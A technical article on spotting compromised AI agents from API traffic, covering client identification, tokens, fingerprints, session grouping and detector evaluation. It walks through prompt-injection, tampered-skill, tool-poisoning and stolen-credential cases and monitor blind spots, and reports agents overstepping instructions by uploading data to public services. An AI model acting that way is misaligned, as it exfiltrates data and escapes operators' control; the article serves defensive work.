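# Detecting compromised AI agents from their traffic at the web application and API protection layer

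## What the protection layer sees of an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and makes a series of calls to tools or APIs to finish a task. An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands through which one program requests data or actions from another. For example, an agent that answers a shop's customers might call one API to look up an order and another to issue a refund. An agent is compromised when an attacker controls some or all of its instructions, tools, software or credentials. The attacker can then use the same calls to steal or do damage.

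Many agents' calls pass through a web application and API protection (WAAP) layer, a set of defences in front of web applications and APIs that can log, compare and block requests. An operator can use its logs to build a baseline, a statistical description of one client's normal traffic, and then look for departures from it, such as a different call rate, other kinds of data or a larger volume. This method works only on what crosses the layer, and much of an agent's activity never does, including most of what would explain why the agent made a given call.

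### The four parts of a WAAP layer

*Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, credits the research firm Gartner with the term WAAP. The term describes a trend among vendors to package four technologies as one product: a web application firewall, bot management, denial-of-service defence and API protection. Gartner's category page, *cloud web application and api protection*, lists the same four as core features.

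A web application firewall (WAF) parses each HTTP request and compares its headers and body with signatures, which are patterns found in known attacks. For example, database code in a name field matches the signature of SQL injection, an attack that sends unauthorized commands to a database. Chandramouli and Butcher consider a WAF an excellent but incomplete first step. It can detect the database code, but it cannot check that the name has fewer than 100 characters, because it generally lacks the particular API's rules for valid input.

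Bot management uses signals such as source address, credentials and pattern of use over time to judge whether a client is a malicious script, and then blocks the client or sets it a challenge such as a CAPTCHA. This helps less with agents, because every legitimate client of a machine-to-machine API is a program and a test for humans can't separate the legitimate clients from the malicious ones. Chandramouli and Butcher concede that good and bad traffic are harder to tell apart on these APIs. Denial-of-service defence deals with floods of traffic from many sources, usually at the edge of the network, so it does little to detect an agent that reads a few hundred more records than it should.

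API protection is the least precise of the four labels. Depending on the product, it can include an inventory of APIs, authentication, rate limits, and analysis of the data in requests and responses. Some products tag sensitive data as it passes through, which is probably the most useful feature for finding a compromised agent.

The package may not recognise AI agents as such. Forrester's *Move Over, WAF* notes that bot and agent trust management, which covers the question of which AI agents to trust, is not typically part of these platforms today. Vendors are adding pieces. F5's *WAAP Evolution* (2025), for example, proposes a fifth component, the AI gateway, which checks the prompts sent to a language model and the responses it returns.

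### Why a signature rule raises no alert

In an invented example, an online shop runs an order-support agent that handles 40 tasks an hour for 12 hours a day. Each task takes about 6 calls, so the shop's APIs receive about 240 calls an hour from the agent, or 2,880 a day. The shop has 60 API endpoints (separate addresses, each with its own function), and the agent uses five of them: order lookup, delivery status, customer record, refund request and ticket note. It reads one customer record per task, or 480 a day.

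Suppose an attacker sends the shop a message containing a hidden instruction, and the agent starts to read the records of customers who haven't asked for anything. Each API request carries the agent's valid credential, goes to an endpoint the agent uses every day, and gives a customer number in the correct format. No part of the request resembles an attack, so it doesn't match any signature rule. It also passes a check on the format of its fields, and it passes a permissions check if the shop gave the agent access to every customer's record. The API returns the data with status 200, the HTTP code for success. Monitoring tools commonly treat a service that returns 200 as healthy, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that for an agent the code is not evidence that it behaved correctly.

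The difference shows only across requests, for example when an agent that used to fetch one customer record per task now fetches thirty. Chandramouli and Butcher make two recommendations that fit this case. For APIs that expose generative AI, they recommend extending inspection of requests and responses to the behaviour of whole sessions. They also advise developers to label each API field with the kind of data it holds, so that a gateway can log the flow of sensitive data and block transfers of significant amounts. Both recommendations come from a guideline and have no measured detection rate behind them.

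### One task, from request to reply

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture that most agent frameworks share: a language model that reasons, a tool framework that carries out actions, and a control loop that passes prompts and results between them. The order-support agent would handle one task as follows.

1. A customer asks on the shop's chat page where her parcel is. If the chat page also sits behind the protection layer, the layer can record her message.
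2. The control loop sends the message to the language model, along with the agent's standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use. This request usually goes to an outside model provider. A gateway on the agent's outgoing route can record it, but a layer in front of the shop's APIs cannot.
3. The model returns a tool call, that is, the name of a function and its arguments: delivery status, order 58213. The outgoing gateway can record this as well.
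4. The tool framework turns the tool call into an HTTP request to the shop's API. It may do so through a server that speaks MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open protocol through which agents find and call tools. The request now crosses the protection layer, which can record the time, the endpoint, the credential and the arguments.
5. The API's response returns through the layer, which can record the status, the size and, if it inspects content, the kinds of data inside.
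6. The control loop adds the response to the model's input, and the model picks the next call. After about six calls it writes the customer a reply.

If the agent reads a file or runs a script on its own machine along the way, no request crosses the layer at all.

The agent's software usually keeps its own record of these steps. Under the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, each agent invocation, model call and tool call becomes a timed step in a trace. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that uses such traces to connect a wrong answer to the call that produced it. The traces are very good for ordinary debugging but have an obvious weakness for security. As Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy*, the record contains only what the agent reports about itself, so its value depends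 on the agent's cooperation. They add that some model providers return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, so the log shows the agent's actions but not the reasoning behind them.

### Three places to observe the traffic

An operator can put a monitor in front of the APIs the agent calls, on the agent's outgoing route, or outside both. API, MCP and AI gateways sit on the outgoing route. *AI Security at Machine Speed* (Beal, 2026), an article for a security vendor, recommends routing all of a company's internal and external AI traffic through one managed gateway. Monitors outside both places run on the agent's own machine or read from the platform where the agent runs. Akamai says its Agent Security product connects to agent platforms in read-only mode, analyses agents away from the live traffic, and blocks only through an AI gateway or the platform's own controls.

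| Position | What a monitor there can record | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the APIs (WAAP layer, API gateway) | Every request that arrives through the layer, whichever client sent it; the size of each response and, with content inspection, the kinds of data in it | Prompts and model reasoning; files and programs on the agent's machine; calls to other companies' services; internal calls that go around the layer |
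| On the agent's outgoing route (API, MCP or AI gateway) | Calls to any destination that the operator routes through the gateway; tool names, arguments and results at an MCP gateway; prompts and model replies at an AI gateway | Connections that avoid the gateway; actions on the agent's machine; reasoning that the provider withholds or encrypts; requests from another machine with a stolen credential |
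| Outside both (monitor on the agent's machine, read-only link to the agent platform) | On the machine: programs run, files opened, hosts contacted. On the platform: conversations, retrieved documents, tool definitions | On the machine: the purpose of an action. On the platform: whatever the platform does not log. In either case: requests from another machine with a stolen credential |

The entries on stolen credentials matter most in deciding where to start. An attacker who copies the agent's credential and uses it from a different computer bypasses the agent's gateway and machine, but must still reach the shop's APIs to get the data. A monitor in front of the APIs can't detect an agent sending a stolen file straight to an attacker's server. But it needs nothing from whoever runs the agent, so it also covers agents that belong to partners or customers.

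However, the protection layer sees only the traffic that goes through it. Chandramouli and Butcher warn that an attacker inside a network can bypass a gateway at the perimeter and all its checks. Programs inside a company also often call internal APIs directly. The order-support agent could do the same with no attacker involved, if a developer once gave it an internal address. Chandramouli and Butcher propose that each service refuse traffic that did not come through the gateway, or demand a credential that proves it did.

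Zheng and colleagues staged an attack that the API side would have missed because it would have produced no requests to the company's own APIs. They asked a coding agent to download and build a software project. The project's README file pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt, which led the agent to read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to a collection server under the guise of a build step. Their monitor, which combines decrypted model traffic with events from the operating system's kernel, captured the chain from the web page to the outgoing data. It merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model classified the result as an attack. This was a single demonstration, and Zheng and colleagues report no false positive rate for the second model's classifications. It shows that the evidence exists on the machine, but it shows less about how reliably a monitor can pick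 it out.

### What each kind of compromise leaves in the traffic

An attacker injects instructions by planting text in something the agent reads, such as a customer message, a web page or a document. The agent then follows them with its own credential from its own machine, so the client is unchanged and any trace must be in which calls the agent makes. The order-support agent might read thirty customer records in one task, or call one of the 55 endpoints it has never used. If the instructions make it do something small and ordinary, such as issue a single refund to the wrong person, the pattern of calls may not change.

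If an attacker instead steals the agent's credential, the calls may look ordinary but come from a different client, so the signs are an unfamiliar network address, different client software or an odd hour. The order-support agent works 12 hours a day, so any call under its credential in the other 12 needs an explanation. The genuine agent also keeps working, so the API logs will contain calls that are missing from the agent's own record. Imperva's *API Security for AI Agents* lists similar checks that the company is building, for cloned tokens, tokens used from odd locations and tokens used by an unexpected agent, but gives no measurements. All these checks assume that the layer can tell one agent's requests from another's, which is a separate problem.

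A tampered tool or dependency is the hardest of these to find from traffic. Bühler and colleagues give an example using an agent skill for checking citations. A skill is a folder of instructions and helper scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of work. An attacker adds an instruction to run a script before reporting, and the script uploads the user's private SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines) to an outside server before performing the expected validation. The agent's log shows one successful tool call. The operating system's log shows a program opening the key file and then connecting to the outside server, but a layer in front of the company's APIs would record neither event.

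A tampered tool can also use the agent's API credential, and then its requests do reach the protection layer. They come from the right machine with the right credential, but the model did not initiate them. An operator can discover this only by comparing the API logs with the tool calls at an outgoing gateway. In an attack known as tool poisoning, the attacker alters only the tool's description, the text the model uses to work out what the tool does. Because this attack works by misleading the model, its effect on traffic resembles that of injected instructions. Wallarm's *Agentic AI Protection*, the documentation of an API security product, places tool poisoning outside the product's API-layer protection. Akamai says that its platform-side product detects changes to a tool's definition.

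### Agents that exceed their scope with no attacker

Even when no attacker is involved, an agent can do things that nobody asked for. Bühler and colleagues cite two cases that OpenAI disclosed. In one, an agent that had already retrieved the correct data uploaded it without authorisation to a public text-sharing site, solely to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the other, several agents were building a spreadsheet and had been told to use local files only. A fault kept them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service instead. In network traffic, either case would be hard to distinguish from exfiltration, the removal of data from an organisation without permission, and in a sense both were exfiltration.

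Milder versions seem to be common. Bühler and colleagues ran coding agents three times on each of a set of benchmark tasks and looked at the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests. In 16 of them (18.2%), two human assessors found activity unrelated to the task in at least one run, most often a connection to an irrelevant outside service. The rate varied widely between models. It was 11 of 27 combinations for DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash, 3 of 21 for Z.ai's glm-5.3-flash and 2 of 40 for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. These agents had a command line and open network access. An order-support agent limited to five endpoints has far fewer ways to do something unrelated to its task, so its rate would presumably be lower.

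A traffic alert shows that an agent has departed from its normal behaviour, but not why. For the first few minutes the reason may not matter much, because an agent that is reading thirty customer records per task needs to be stopped whatever the cause. It matters afterwards, because a stolen credential has to be replaced, while an agent that does more than its task requires needs narrower permissions.

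### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of compromises that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal sessions or time windows that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real compromises.

The security test in Bühler and colleagues' study provides figures for all three. They ran five attacks delivered through tampered skills, each five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs. The agent carried out the malicious behaviour in 18 runs. The monitor, which applies fixed rules to operating-system calls, flagged 14 of these, so recall was 78%. In the four runs it missed, a script added an attacker's address to the settings of a code repository, but the agent never sent anything to that address, so no rule applied. The monitor raised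 no alerts in the other 32 runs, so the false positive rate was zero and precision was 100%.

Those last two figures look better than they are. Zero false alerts in 32 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an actual false positive rate of up to about 9%, which would produce about 43 false alerts a day across the order-support agent's 480 daily tasks. Precision also depends on how often attacks happen, and in this test the agent misbehaved in more than a third of all runs. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal tasks and catches the one real compromise among a day's 480 tasks, it will also raise about five false alerts, and its precision that day will be about 17%.

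The workload also depends on the unit of the false positive rate, so a rate quoted without its unit is nearly useless to whoever has to answer the alerts. For this agent, a rate of 1% per task means about five false alerts a day, whereas 1% per hour of traffic, at 12 working hours a day, means about one every eight days.

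## Tying requests to one agent and one task

A baseline describes one client, so it is useful only if the layer can identify that client's requests. Suppose the shop gives its order-support agent the same API key as a stock-checking agent that makes 5,000 calls an hour. If an attacker doubles the order-support agent's traffic from 240 calls an hour to 480, the traffic under the shared key rises by less than 5%, and probably nobody will notice.

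Spreading one agent over many identities makes a change in its activity harder to detect. If the shop runs the agent as eight copies, each with its own key, each key accounts for about five customer records an hour instead of 40. Random variation matters more in a small count. If tasks arrive at random, an hourly count of 40 typically varies by about 6 and a count of 5 by about 2. A doubling is therefore about six times the usual variation for the whole agent, but only about twice for one copy. If the platform creates a new key every time it starts a copy, no key builds up a history. It is better to give the agent one lasting identity and each copy a separate label, so that an operator can add the copies together or look at one alone.

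### Six ways to identify a client

The table lists the common identification methods, roughly from weakest to strongest. An RFC is a numbered document in the series where the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes its standards.

| Means | What a valid request shows | Would a copy work on another machine? | Standardisation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address and user-agent string | The network address the request came from, and the name the client gives its software | The string, yes; the address, only with access to that network | Ordinary parts of internet protocols, never meant as proof of identity |
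| API key | The sender knows a secret | Yes | No common standard |
| OAuth client | The sender holds a token that the authorization server issued to this client | Yes, until the token expires | Published (RFC 6749 and RFC 6750, 2012) |
| Delegated token | The same, plus the user for whom the agent is acting | Yes, until the token expires | Basic format published (RFC 8693, 2020); rules for agents still in draft |
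| Mutual TLS | The sender holds the private key that belongs to a certificate | Only if the attacker also copies the private key | Published as part of TLS; RFC 8705 (2020) ties OAuth tokens to certificates |
| Signed request | A holder of a private key signed certain parts of this message | An attacker can replay a captured signature until it expires | RFC 9421 published in 2024; Web Bot Auth still in draft |

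**IP address and user-agent string.** The user-agent string is text the client supplies about itself, so anyone can copy it. IP addresses are harder to fake but hard to interpret. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that a cloud platform owns the addresses its customers use, so little ties an address to the company renting it. Several agents may also share one outgoing address, and one agent may use many.

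An API key is a string that the client sends with every request. It identifies an agent only if the shop issued it to that agent alone. Developers tend to copy keys into scripts, configuration files and other agents, and a key usually works until somebody replaces it.

OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to an API. The agent proves its identity to an authorization server, which issues an access token for the agent to send to the API. The token typically lasts minutes or hours, which limits the damage if it is stolen. But an ordinary access token is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it, as thieves showed in 2025 with integration tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift. And if a company registers its whole agent platform as a single client, the client ID doesn't show which agent sent a request.

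A **delegated token** has one field for the user (*sub*, for subject) and another for the program acting on the user's behalf (*act*, for actor). It is no harder to steal than other tokens, but it lets the layer check each request against the user it was made for. Suppose a customer logs in to the chat page and the agent's token names her as the subject. If the agent then asks for another customer's record, the API can detect the mismatch from that request alone and refuse it, without a baseline. This would stop much of the injection attack on the order-support agent, because the agent would have a token only for the attacker's own account when it handled the attacker's message.

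The standards for agents are unsettled. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that existing specifications provide the *act* field but no consistent way to describe the actor across different kinds of token. Two systems may therefore record the same agent differently. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a token for a single transaction, with the agent in *act* and the person or system it works for in *sub*. Both are individual proposals. An earlier draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), would have recorded the chain from user to agent in the token, but it has expired. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) probably has the most institutional support. An IETF working group on the identity of software services has adopted it and continued it under a new name. Its June 2026 version sets out best practices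 for using existing standards and defines no new protocol.

**Mutual TLS.** In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The key never crosses the network, so an attacker can't copy it from logged requests. If the operator also binds the access token to the certificate, a stolen token doesn't work without the key. The check happens where the encrypted connection ends, so a content delivery network in front of the protection layer must verify the certificate and pass on the result. A certificate may also identify a machine that runs several agents, in which case it doesn't show which agent sent a request.

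### Signed requests and Web Bot Auth

Under RFC 9421, the client selects parts of a request, such as the method, host name and path, and signs them with a private key. It sends the signature in one header and the list of signed parts in another. The server rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the client's public key. Unlike a client certificate, the signature travels with the request, so it can pass through proxies that do not change the signed parts.

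Web Bot Auth sets out how automated clients can use these signatures to identify themselves. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google edit the draft, and an IETF working group issued its first version of it on 1 September 2026. A signed request carries the address of a web page where the agent's operator publishes its public keys. The server fetches the keys from that address and treats the address as the agent's identity, so the operator can change keys without losing the agent's history. According to a blog post, *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent this way, and Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel verify such signatures.

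Meunier and Major require the client to sign, at minimum, either the host name or the full web address, along with the address of its key and the signature's start and expiry times. They recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. A signature over the host name alone is valid for any method, path or body until it expires, so somebody who captures a signed delivery lookup could attach the signature to a refund request. The shop can prevent this by requiring its agent to sign the method, the path and a digest of the body, and to include a number that the server accepts only once.

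A stolen signing key is harder to deal with because the draft provides no way to revoke it. The operator can remove the key from its page, but each server keeps accepting the key until that server's cached copy of the page expires. The draft also advises developers who want to tell two agents apart to give each one its own key and key address.

Web Bot Auth is useful mainly because the agent and website need no prior relationship, which suits agents that belong to customers or other companies. The shop can install its own agent's certificate or public key at the protection layer, so mutual TLS with bound tokens is probably the better choice for that agent today.

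### Who sent the request and who is steering

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature gives no information about who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether it has permission to make the request. In an injection attack, the agent's ordinary software signs every call the model returns, whether the shop or the attacker wanted it, so the attacker's calls also carry valid signatures. A tampered tool on the agent's machine can also produce valid signatures if it has access to the signing key.

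Akamai describes how someone might trick an authenticated shopping agent into logging in under several accounts and buying several products during a sale. It argues that bot management should flag this even though the agent's credentials are valid. It adds that a site must be able to distinguish the agent's users if it wants to block only the person misusing it, which is another argument for tokens that name the user.

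Operators can also limit what a compromised model can sign. In a mailing-list comment on the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, Bu (2026) suggests separating the component that uses credentials from the one that plans in natural language. The credential component can then enforce a narrow policy even after an injection has compromised the planner. For example, it could refuse to sign more than one customer lookup per support ticket. That limit would stop an attacker from reading thirty records in one task, but not from sending a single refund to the wrong person.

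### Fingerprints of the client software

Before encryption begins, a client sends the server a message listing the TLS versions, encryption methods and optional extensions it supports. These lists vary between software libraries, so they give away information about the client. JA3, which engineers at Salesforce published in 2017, condenses several of these fields into one short code. It became less useful for browsers when Chrome began shuffling the order of its TLS extensions, which changed the code from one connection to the next. JA4, which the security company FoxIO released in 2023, sorts the lists first and leaves part of its code readable. A JA4 fingerprint that begins *t13d1516h2* describes a TLS 1.3 connection over TCP to a named domain, with 15 encryption methods, 16 extensions and HTTP/2.

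Neither is a formal internet standard, and neither identifies an agent. Two agents built with the same version of the same library have the same fingerprint, and an attacker can install that library too. A fingerprint is more useful for checking an identity the agent has already claimed. For example, it can show that the order-support agent's token, which had always come from a Python library, now comes from a program written in Go.

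A behavioural fingerprint describes what a client does after it connects, such as the order and timing of its calls or its handling of cookies. *When AI Agents Become Bots* (Harrell, 2026) describes a 31-day campaign in which an open-source library logged in to a consumer platform on behalf of AI assistants and other tools. Harrell's employer, the security company Cequence, blocked 3.51 million login attempts. It attributes 3.09 million to 118 fingerprints, based on unusual cookie handling and the lack of a normal browser session before login. The library's users tried unsuccessfully to get around the blocking by rotating through ten user-agent strings and moving to other networks.

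The case shows that changing the user-agent string hides little. But Harrell gives no false positive rate, and the 118 fingerprints covered a library that served hundreds of thousands of people, so they identified software rather than individual clients. The strongest signal would also be useless on the shop's APIs, where legitimate clients don't have a browser session either.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of software on Windows computers, shows the limits of detecting agents by behaviour alone. It compared synthetic agents with "behavioural twins", which are the same programs talking to a service that isn't an AI. Two rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged every twin. A detector that also used the identity of the remote service flagged none of them, and it detected each of the 12 agents in most of its five runs. The test used one workstation and was too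 small to rank detectors, but the underlying argument seems right: if two clients behave identically, analysing their behaviour can't separate them.

### AgentPrint and encrypted agent traffic

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurement of how distinctive an agent's traffic is. It tests whether an eavesdropper could tell from encrypted traffic which agent a person was using. The researchers chose 50 popular GPTs, which are custom agents on OpenAI's ChatGPT platform, and wrote 150 prompts for each. An automated browser sent the prompts while a capture program recorded the packets. After removing poor samples, the researchers had 7,311 recordings.

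Their system, AgentPrint, divides each recording into 1,800 equal slices of time and counts the packets and bytes in each direction for each slice. A neural network learns which patterns belong to which agent. They report macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each agent, then averages those scores across agents. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Agents in the test | All traffic during the conversation | Only traffic with the agent service |
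|---|---|---|
| The 50 known agents | 0.866 | 0.824 |
| The 50 known agents, plus others the system had to recognise as unknown | 0.848 | 0.812 |

These are high scores for a choice among 50 agents, where a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues probably raised the scores by leaving out GPTs that used no special capability and discarding text-only replies of fewer than 500 characters, since the agents AgentPrint confused most often were general-purpose ones that mainly returned text. But they also gave similar agents identical prompts to make them harder to tell apart.

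The recordings cover traffic between a person's browser and the agent, whereas the shop's protection layer records traffic between the agent and the APIs. The GPTs made their tool calls from OpenAI's servers, so AgentPrint could detect those calls only indirectly, for example from a pause before the reply. A layer that decrypts requests can read the endpoint, the arguments and the order of calls. With this much richer information, it could probably separate agents with different jobs at least as well. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and none of their agents was compromised or trying to imitate another.

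A fingerprint this accurate could be very useful as a check on a credential, but it could not replace one. With all traffic included, AgentPrint correctly assigned 86.7% of recordings from the 50 known agents. If the shop identified its agents this way with the same error rate, it would misattribute about 64 of the order-support agent's 480 daily tasks.

### One token, two clients

The easiest compromise to detect is a stolen credential that the thief uses while the genuine agent is still running. Suppose the order-support agent normally makes about four calls a minute from the shop's own cloud region, using a Python library. At 14:10, while those calls continue as usual, requests for customer records start arriving with the same token from a hosting company's network in another country, with the TLS fingerprint of a Go program.

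The shop could write the rule like this: raise an alert if the same token arrives within ten minutes from two clients that differ in both network and TLS fingerprint. It needs no long history and no inspection of content. It compares exact tokens because a genuine new copy of the agent would usually request a token of its own, and it requires two differences because either one alone often has an innocent cause:

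- If the shop moves the agent to another cloud region, the network changes but the library and its fingerprint stay the same.
- A library upgrade can change the user-agent string, the fingerprint or both, while the network stays the same. An update to the operating system's encryption library can change the fingerprint alone.
- When the platform starts an extra copy to handle a busy hour, the address is new but usually lies in a familiar range.
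- A new outgoing proxy that opens its own TLS connections changes the network and fingerprint of every copy at about the same time.
- A developer who borrows the production token to test something from home looks exactly like a thief.

The analyst can explain most of these cases from deployment records and settle the last by asking the developer. If a move to a new region coincides with a library upgrade, old and new copies of the agent may run side by side for several minutes. Their separate tokens should prevent an alert, unless the copies share a token through a common cache. With a plain API key, every copy sends the same string, so the shop can't tell the copies apart by key and has to rely on its deployment records instead.

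The rule misses a thief who works from the agent's own machine, or who rents a server in the same cloud region and uses the same library. It also fails if the thief waits until the agent stops for the night, although calls at that hour are themselves suspicious. If the shop binds tokens to certificates, the API refuses the copied token. The operator should still alert on the refusal, since a valid token with the wrong certificate has few innocent explanations.

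### Dividing the traffic into tasks

Once the layer can identify an agent, it can count the agent's calls per hour. To detect that the agent fetched thirty customer records in one task, it must also determine which task each call belongs to. The simplest way is to use a task identifier. When a customer opens a conversation, the agent's control loop generates a random number and adds it to the header of every API call for that conversation. The layer then groups calls by agent and task number. Many systems already do something similar for debugging, using a standard header called *traceparent* to carry a trace number from one service to the next.

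Ordinary program code should set this number, because a model that writes its own headers could follow an injected instruction to change them. An attacker who controls the agent's software or has stolen its credential can still invent a new number for every call, so each false task contains only one record. To prevent this, a separate service could issue a signed token for each task, only in response to a real customer conversation.

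Without an identifier, the layer has to use the gaps between calls to guess where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose a task takes 20 seconds, and the layer starts a new session after 30 seconds without a call. The order-support agent begins a task every 90 seconds on average, but customers arrive at random, so about 43% of tasks will begin less than 50 seconds after the previous one began. The layer will merge each of these with the task before it. A shorter limit merges fewer tasks, but it splits a task in two whenever the language model takes longer than the limit to choose the next call. Thirty records would still stand out in a merged session, but three might not, because a session made up of three ordinary tasks also contains three records.

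Grouping calls by support-ticket number is safer than grouping them by customer number, provided that the chat system assigns the ticket number and the agent can't change it. A legitimate task usually concerns one customer, so grouping by customer number would split the theft of thirty records into thirty normal-looking sessions with one record each.

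## Choosing between metadata and full content

Once the layer can assign each call to an agent and a task, the operator has to decide how much of the call to keep. Metadata includes details such as the time, endpoint, caller, status and size of a request. Content is the arguments the agent sent and the data it got back. Metadata takes up little space and exposes less about customers, but it can't reveal attacks that change only the content. Storing content records what those attacks change, but it also copies customer data into the log.

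As a middle course, the layer can read the content as it passes, work out a few facts from it, and store only those facts.

### What each option records for one call

Suppose the order-support agent looks up a customer's record at 14:10. The table shows what the log would hold under each option.

| Field | Metadata only | Metadata and derived facts | Full content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and duration | 14:10:07, 85 ms | Same | Same |
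| Caller and task | Order-support agent, task 7f3a | Same | Same |
| Endpoint | Customer record, read | Same | Same |
| Result | Status 200, 2,140 bytes | Same | Same |
| Customer | Nothing | A code standing for the customer; whether the record belongs to the person in the chat | Customer number 30417 |
| Data returned | Nothing | Contact details, 1 record; order history, 3 rows | The name, address, phone number and three past orders |

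Many APIs put the customer number in the web address, as in */customers/30417*, so a log of full addresses contains identifiers even if the operator thinks of it as metadata. The shop should log the pattern */customers/{id}* instead.

All three options work without the agent's cooperation. *TraceAegis* (2025), for example, describes a detector that reads each tool's input, output and place in the sequence from gateway logs, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

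If the operator keeps content, arguments and responses are useful for different things. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark that audits what data agents acquire, logs both but evaluates the agent only on the data returned. This makes sense because the same customer number in a request might return one phone number or ten years of orders.

### Zavrak's comparison of metadata and content

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of detectors that use metadata with detectors that use content to separate attacked agent sessions from normal ones. Most of the data came from RAS-Eval, a public benchmark with 80 tasks and 34 tools, such as calendars, files and databases. It supplied 605 normal sessions, run with eight language models, and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacker altered the arguments of tool calls in 7.2% of the attacked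 sessions, the responses in 11.1%, and both in 81.9%. Zavrak also used ATBench, which has 999 usable sessions, about half of them unsafe. These sessions involve 2,084 tools but are short, with a median of two or three calls.

Zavrak turned each session into a graph with one node per tool call. Links connect consecutive calls, and also any two calls where text from the earlier call's response reappears in the later call's arguments. For example, the second kind of link connects a call that reads a file to a later call that emails its contents.

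In the metadata version, each node holds the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments. A hash is a number computed from a text. It changes when the text changes but carries none of the text's meaning. In the content version, each node holds two sentence embeddings, one for the arguments and one for the response. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 384, that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zavrak used only the first 512 characters of each text.

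The study's main metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the alert threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Data | Detector | Input | AUROC |
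|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | GraphSAGE, a neural network for graphs | Metadata | 0.640 |
| RAS-Eval | GraphSAGE | Content | 0.917 |
| RAS-Eval | Neural network without the graph | Content | 0.896 |
| RAS-Eval | XGBoost, a combination of many decision trees | Content | 0.975 |
| ATBench | GraphSAGE | Content | 0.762 |
| ATBench | XGBoost | Content | 0.758 |

On RAS-Eval, switching from metadata to content improved GraphSAGE's results far more than switching models did when content was already in use. The graph added little, and XGBoost did best without it, using only the average and maximum of the embeddings across each session's calls. It detected 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal ones, which would mean dozens of false alerts each day at 480 tasks a day.

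The metadata figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs. The ATBench scores are much lower, which Zavrak attributes to shorter sessions and subtler attacks. XGBoost wrongly flagged 27.4% of normal sessions on that benchmark. The study reports no metadata result for ATBench, so metadata and content can be compared on only one benchmark.

AUROC also doesn't measure precision, the share of alerts that are real, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) describe a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision at their chosen threshold would be 7.6%.

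### Keeping test tasks out of training

The 0.640 for metadata comes from a test on tasks that the detector had never seen. Zavrak put 70% of the tasks in the training set, 10% in a validation set and 20% in the test set, with no task in more than one. When Zavrak instead divided the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the AUROC of a metadata detector rose from 0.640 to 0.898. With content it rose from 0.891 to 0.992. (Both comparisons used GAT, another neural network for graphs.)

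The inflation happens because different tasks use different tools. A detector can score well by recognising a task from its tools and memorising whether sessions of that task were usually attacked, without learning anything about attacks. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a detector for injected instructions, keeps test tasks out of training for the same reason.

Anyone buying a monitor should therefore ask how the vendor divided its test data. The 0.640 does not predict how well a baseline would work for the order-support agent, because Zavrak did not test that kind of monitor. Zavrak trained one detector on labelled attacks across many tasks, whereas a baseline compares one agent with its own history. The order-support agent does the same few tasks every day, so it is legitimate and useful for its monitor to learn which tools those tasks normally use.

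### Swapped arguments and bulk extraction

If an attacker gets the agent to refund order 58231 instead of order 58213, the metadata barely changes. The agent still makes one refund request to the usual endpoint with the usual credential, and it gets back a confirmation of about the same length. A hash of the arguments would change, but it changes with every order, so a new value doesn't indicate an attack.

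Content helps less with this attack than the overall scores suggest. In one run of the GraphSAGE content detector, Zavrak found a recall of 0.869 when the attacker altered both arguments and responses, 0.818 when the attacker altered only responses, and 0.368 (21 of 57 sessions) when the attacker altered only arguments. Zavrak explains that replacing a single value, such as a file path, changes the embedding so little that it may stay within normal variation. Two order numbers that differ by a couple of digits are presumably at least as hard to tell apart.

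The detector missed most of the sessions where only the arguments changed, which is a serious problem for the shop because those sessions are the most like its own case. In 93% of the RAS-Eval attacks, the attacker altered a tool's response, which is possible when the attacker controls the tool. Someone who has only slipped an instruction into a customer message can't normally change what the shop's own APIs return.

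To detect the swapped refund, the monitor has to compare the order number with the order the customer asked about. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system built on this idea that records where each argument value came from. One of its checks allows an action only if the values are on an allowlist and came from trusted sources. With a token that names the customer, the shop's protection layer could run a simpler check of whether the order belongs to her.

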